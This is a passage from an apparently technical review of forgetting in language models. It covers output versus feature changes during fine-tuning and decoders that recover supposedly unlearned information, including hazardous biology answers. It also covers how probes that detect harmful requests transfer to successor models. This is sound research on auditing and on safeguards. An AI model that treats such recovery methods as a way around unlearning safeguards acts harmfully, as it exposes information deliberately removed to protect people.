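In a pretrained model, the old facts come with many different prompts, so no single average applies to all of them. Palit and colleagues instead edited the weights of OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The update to a weight matrix is a sum of simpler changes, each of which depends on one direction of the input and affects one direction of the output. The researchers removed the largest of these from the update to every matrix in the model's main layers.

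They tested recall on 422 facts that the model had known beforehand, after training on one of two kinds of new fact:

- With *invented people*, whose names gave no clue to the answers, recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly returned. The edit removed most of the collapse.
- With *real products* and their manufacturers, recall fell and never returned. The type of product gives a clue to the manufacturer, so the common shift stayed useful and training did not reverse it. The edit still restored most of the old facts.

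Removing a random change of the same size had no effect on recall. The edit also made the model worse at the new facts, but at the same accuracy on new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited one had. This suggests that the edit did more than undo the new training. Palit and colleagues studied only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new fact differed in other ways, so the explanation for the products is less certain than the effect of the edit.

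How much a model seems to have forgotten can therefore depend on when it is tested. A test at the bottom of the collapse would suggest that the model had lost nearly everything about group A, while a later test of the same run would suggest a moderate loss. The number of training steps is a poor guide to the model's phase, because different learning rates and batch sizes moved the lowest point by a factor of three in steps. The lowest point came at nearly the same accuracy on the new facts, so plotting recall of old facts against accuracy on new ones over the whole run makes the phases easier to recognise. Waiting for recall to return is not a reliable test, because it never returned with the real products.

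### Fast suppression and slow drift

In other settings, the output changes early and the features change much later. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured both in an artificial language with a known grammar. Each sequence starts as one symbol. A rule replaces it with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four levels there are 16 tokens. The main experiment used 24 symbols at each level, and each symbol could become any of six pairs, which are in effect synonyms.

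After training a small transformer on this language, Luo and colleagues deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and continued training on sequences that used only the remaining rules. The share of deleted rules in the model's output fell quickly from one half to nearly zero. Rules for the smallest units disappeared first. The time a rule took to disappear grew roughly as 3^(ℓ/2) with its level ℓ, so top-level rules lasted about five times as long as bottom-level rules.

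The features changed only after orders of magnitude more training. Luo and colleagues compared the features of a sequence with those of a copy in which a deleted rule replaced one of the remaining rules. The two sets of features stayed almost identical long after the model had stopped producing deleted rules. During this period, the model could still use a context written with deleted rules to predict what came next.

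The learning rate η affects the two changes differently. The optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by roughly η at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. If the steps all point the same way, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, they partly cancel and the weight moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second.

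| | Time needed | With a learning rate three times lower |
|---|---|---|
| Output stops using deleted rules | Proportional to 1/η | 3 times as long |
| Features of deleted rules change | Proportional to 1/η² | 9 times as long |

The experiments matched these predictions at three learning rates. Luo and colleagues conclude that a consistent gradient changes the output, while accumulated random movement of the weights changes the features. They also changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The features drifted exactly as before, so continued suppression of the deleted rules did not cause the drift.

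A strong enough pull towards the original weights preserved the features for the whole run without slowing the change in output. Weight decay instead made the features change earlier, at a time of about 1/(ηλ), where λ is the strength of the decay. The theory by Lanzillotta and colleagues predicts that old features shrink over the same period.

Luo and colleagues also used a linear probe, but theirs is a narrower test than refitting a probe on an old task. They trained it to identify a symbol from sequences that used only the remaining rules, then tested it on sequences in which a deleted rule had replaced that symbol with a pair. High accuracy means the model represents the deleted rule in the same way as its synonyms. If accuracy falls, the model now represents them differently, but a probe trained on examples of the deleted rules might still identify the symbol. The model's own predictions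 are better evidence of a loss. They became worse for contexts with deleted rules at about the same time as the features changed, so the model could no longer interpret those contexts well.

The relearning results were similar, though they came from a single run. Between the two changes, the model relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. After the features had changed, it relearned only the top level's rules faster than a new network did. But relearning began to slow while the probe was still almost perfectly accurate, because the model had to undo increasingly strong suppression of the deleted rules. Slower relearning therefore does not directly measure the loss of features.

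### English and French

Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French, then continued training it on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100. Its features for French sentences began to deteriorate only after about step 100, when they became more and more like the features of the same sentences with the words shuffled.

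The control in this experiment was a model trained only on English. One test measured how much a relevant French passage helped the model predict the English sentence that followed, compared with unrelated French text. At first, French context helped as much as English context did. By the end of the English-only training, it helped barely more than it helped the control.

In the other test, the model trained on both languages again. When this retraining started from step 100, the model recovered its French almost immediately. When it started from step 1,000 or later, the model needed almost as much training as the control, which had never seen French. By step 1,000, the model had therefore lost nearly all the advantage that its earlier French training gave it on both tests. This is much stronger evidence of genuine forgetting than a fall in probe accuracy alone.

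Zheng and colleagues' model, by contrast, kept almost all of its old facts through 62,500 steps of new training. Their learning rate was 12 times lower, which may partly explain this, but the tasks and models also differed. Luo and colleagues also found the gap between output and features, though only in some cases, in two pretrained models for writing code.

### Decoders for unlearned models

Machine unlearning for language models aims to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous information. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such information remains in the model's features when the model no longer gives it in answers. For each layer, they trained a new output head, or *decoder*, to write the answers from that layer's features. They trained each decoder on 80% of the questions that the model was supposed to forget and tested it on the other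 20%.

After unlearning with a method called NPO, the model answered 2004 when asked what year a television presenter had hosted a party, but a decoder on an earlier layer gave the correct answer, 2005. Across three sets of questions, on invented authors, news articles and hazardous biology, decoders recovered a good deal of information that had largely disappeared from the output.

The RMU method pushes the features of unwanted material away from their old positions. Earlier tests of RMU used linear probes with multiple-choice questions and found little knowledge left in any layer. A model treated with RMU scored 31.2% on the biology questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Yet decoders recovered more from this model than from models treated with NPO or the related SimNPO, which scored 42.5% and 41.6% on the same questions.

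A multiple-choice score depends only on how the model ranks a few options at a single token. Unlearning can scramble that ranking while leaving the rest of the features intact. A decoder predicts every token of a written answer, so it can use information that the choice between A, B, C and D does not reveal.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that a model's features can in principle contain any amount of information that its output doesn't reveal. If moving the features along some direction adds the same amount to every logit, the probabilities don't change, so the output reveals nothing about what that direction encodes. If the amounts are almost the same, the output reveals very little. The proof doesn't show that any particular unlearning method has this effect.

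The decoder experiments lack a never-trained control. A decoder has one weight for each pair of feature and token, more than 100 million for the model tested on news, so it can learn a lot from its own training questions. The 400 questions about invented authors cover only 20 people, so a random split would give the decoder about 16 training questions per author. Some of these might help it answer the remaining four, for instance by giving the author's country or usual subject.

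The study's relearning tests show that this concern is realistic. On news articles, the original model scored 56.3 for reproducing the text. After unlearning and then 75 steps of retraining on a small part of the forgotten material, models treated with two of the methods scored 73.2 and 78.9. Both scores are higher than the original model's, so the retraining must have taught the models something new as well as restoring what they had lost.

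A suitable control would be a model that never trained on the material to be forgotten, with a decoder fitted to it in the same way. This is practical for invented authors, because the control only needs fine-tuning on the other authors. Keeping all questions about an author on the same side of the train-test split would make the test stricter. The corrected share, computed from the decoders' scores, would then estimate how much of the original training's effect remains.

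The same control, a model never trained on the data, would help to judge the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, which trains a model to defeat such decoders. On one test for traces of training data, where lower is better, their method scored −104.6, compared with −1.8 for the original model and between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other methods. Without the control, we can't tell whether such an extreme score means that the model is closer to one that never saw the data or that it has been damaged.

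Retraining a large model without certain pretraining facts usually takes too much compute. Comparing different facts in the same model takes less. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2, whose training data are public, to compare facts that appeared in training with events from after the model's release. Across three model sizes and two kinds of prompt, linear probes scored between 71% and 85% on the seen facts and between 49% and 70% on the unseen ones.

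The probes used the features at the end of a question and a proposed answer, so they tested whether the model represented right and wrong answers differently, not whether it could produce the right answer. The two sets of questions also differed in difficulty. Ye and colleagues removed every unseen question that any of the three models had answered correctly even once in 11 attempts, which may have widened the gap.

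### Probes carried over to successor models

Developers often make a new language model by training an existing one further. Applying the original model's probe to the new model without retraining it tests whether the new model still separates two classes in roughly the same direction. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses this test on probes that detect harmful requests.

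He trained a probe on each of four base models, using 450 prompts from XSTest. Its safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). He then applied each probe to two successors of its base model, one *instruction-tuned* (trained to follow requests) and one *distilled* (trained on reasoning written by a stronger model). He kept the probe's weights and the base model's means and standard deviations.

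To measure rotation, he drew a line in each model from the average features of safe prompts to those of unsafe prompts, then took the angle between the two lines. The table gives the probe's ROC-AUC on the base model and the change, in points, on each successor.

| Base model | AUC on base model | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: change | Instruction-tuned: rotation | Instruction-tuned: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
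| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 87.8 | 34.9° | −0.3 | 33.6° | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.8 | 35.1° | −1.1 | 24.2° | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.9 | 31.2° | +0.3 | 17.4° | +2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.1 | 30.5° | +1.0 | 17.1° | +0.6 |

The size of the rotation did not predict the change. Directions unrelated to safety, such as one that separates prompts beginning with "How" from the rest, rotated by similar amounts during distillation. The changes ranged from −1.5 to +5.3 points on OR-Bench, a separate collection of prompts.

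A rotation of 30 degrees lowers the AUC only slightly, even in the simplest case. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with equal spread and means d′ standard deviations apart, the AUC is Φ(d′/√2). An AUC of 93 corresponds to d′ = 2.09. If both classes are round clouds, rotating them by 30 degrees leaves cos 30°, or 87%, of this separation, which gives d′ = 1.81 and an AUC of 90. The probes on the distilled models kept more, between 88% and 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe found. Part of the rotation was probably in directions where the probe has no weight.

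The probes partly detected the wording of the prompts. On XSTest, a classifier given only the text reached an AUC of 72.8, well below every probe. On OR-Bench it reached 64.0, while the probes on the base models scored between 66.9 and 84.0. For one model, the probe's lead was only about 3 points.

The thresholds transferred badly between collections. Tsatsos set each base model's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because these received lower scores overall. At the probes' default threshold, the base models flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench that sounded dangerous, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

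AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if further training raised the scores of all prompts equally. Accuracy at a fixed threshold, however, could fall sharply. Choosing a new threshold, which is equivalent to adding a logit offset when there are two classes, would correct this without retraining the probe.
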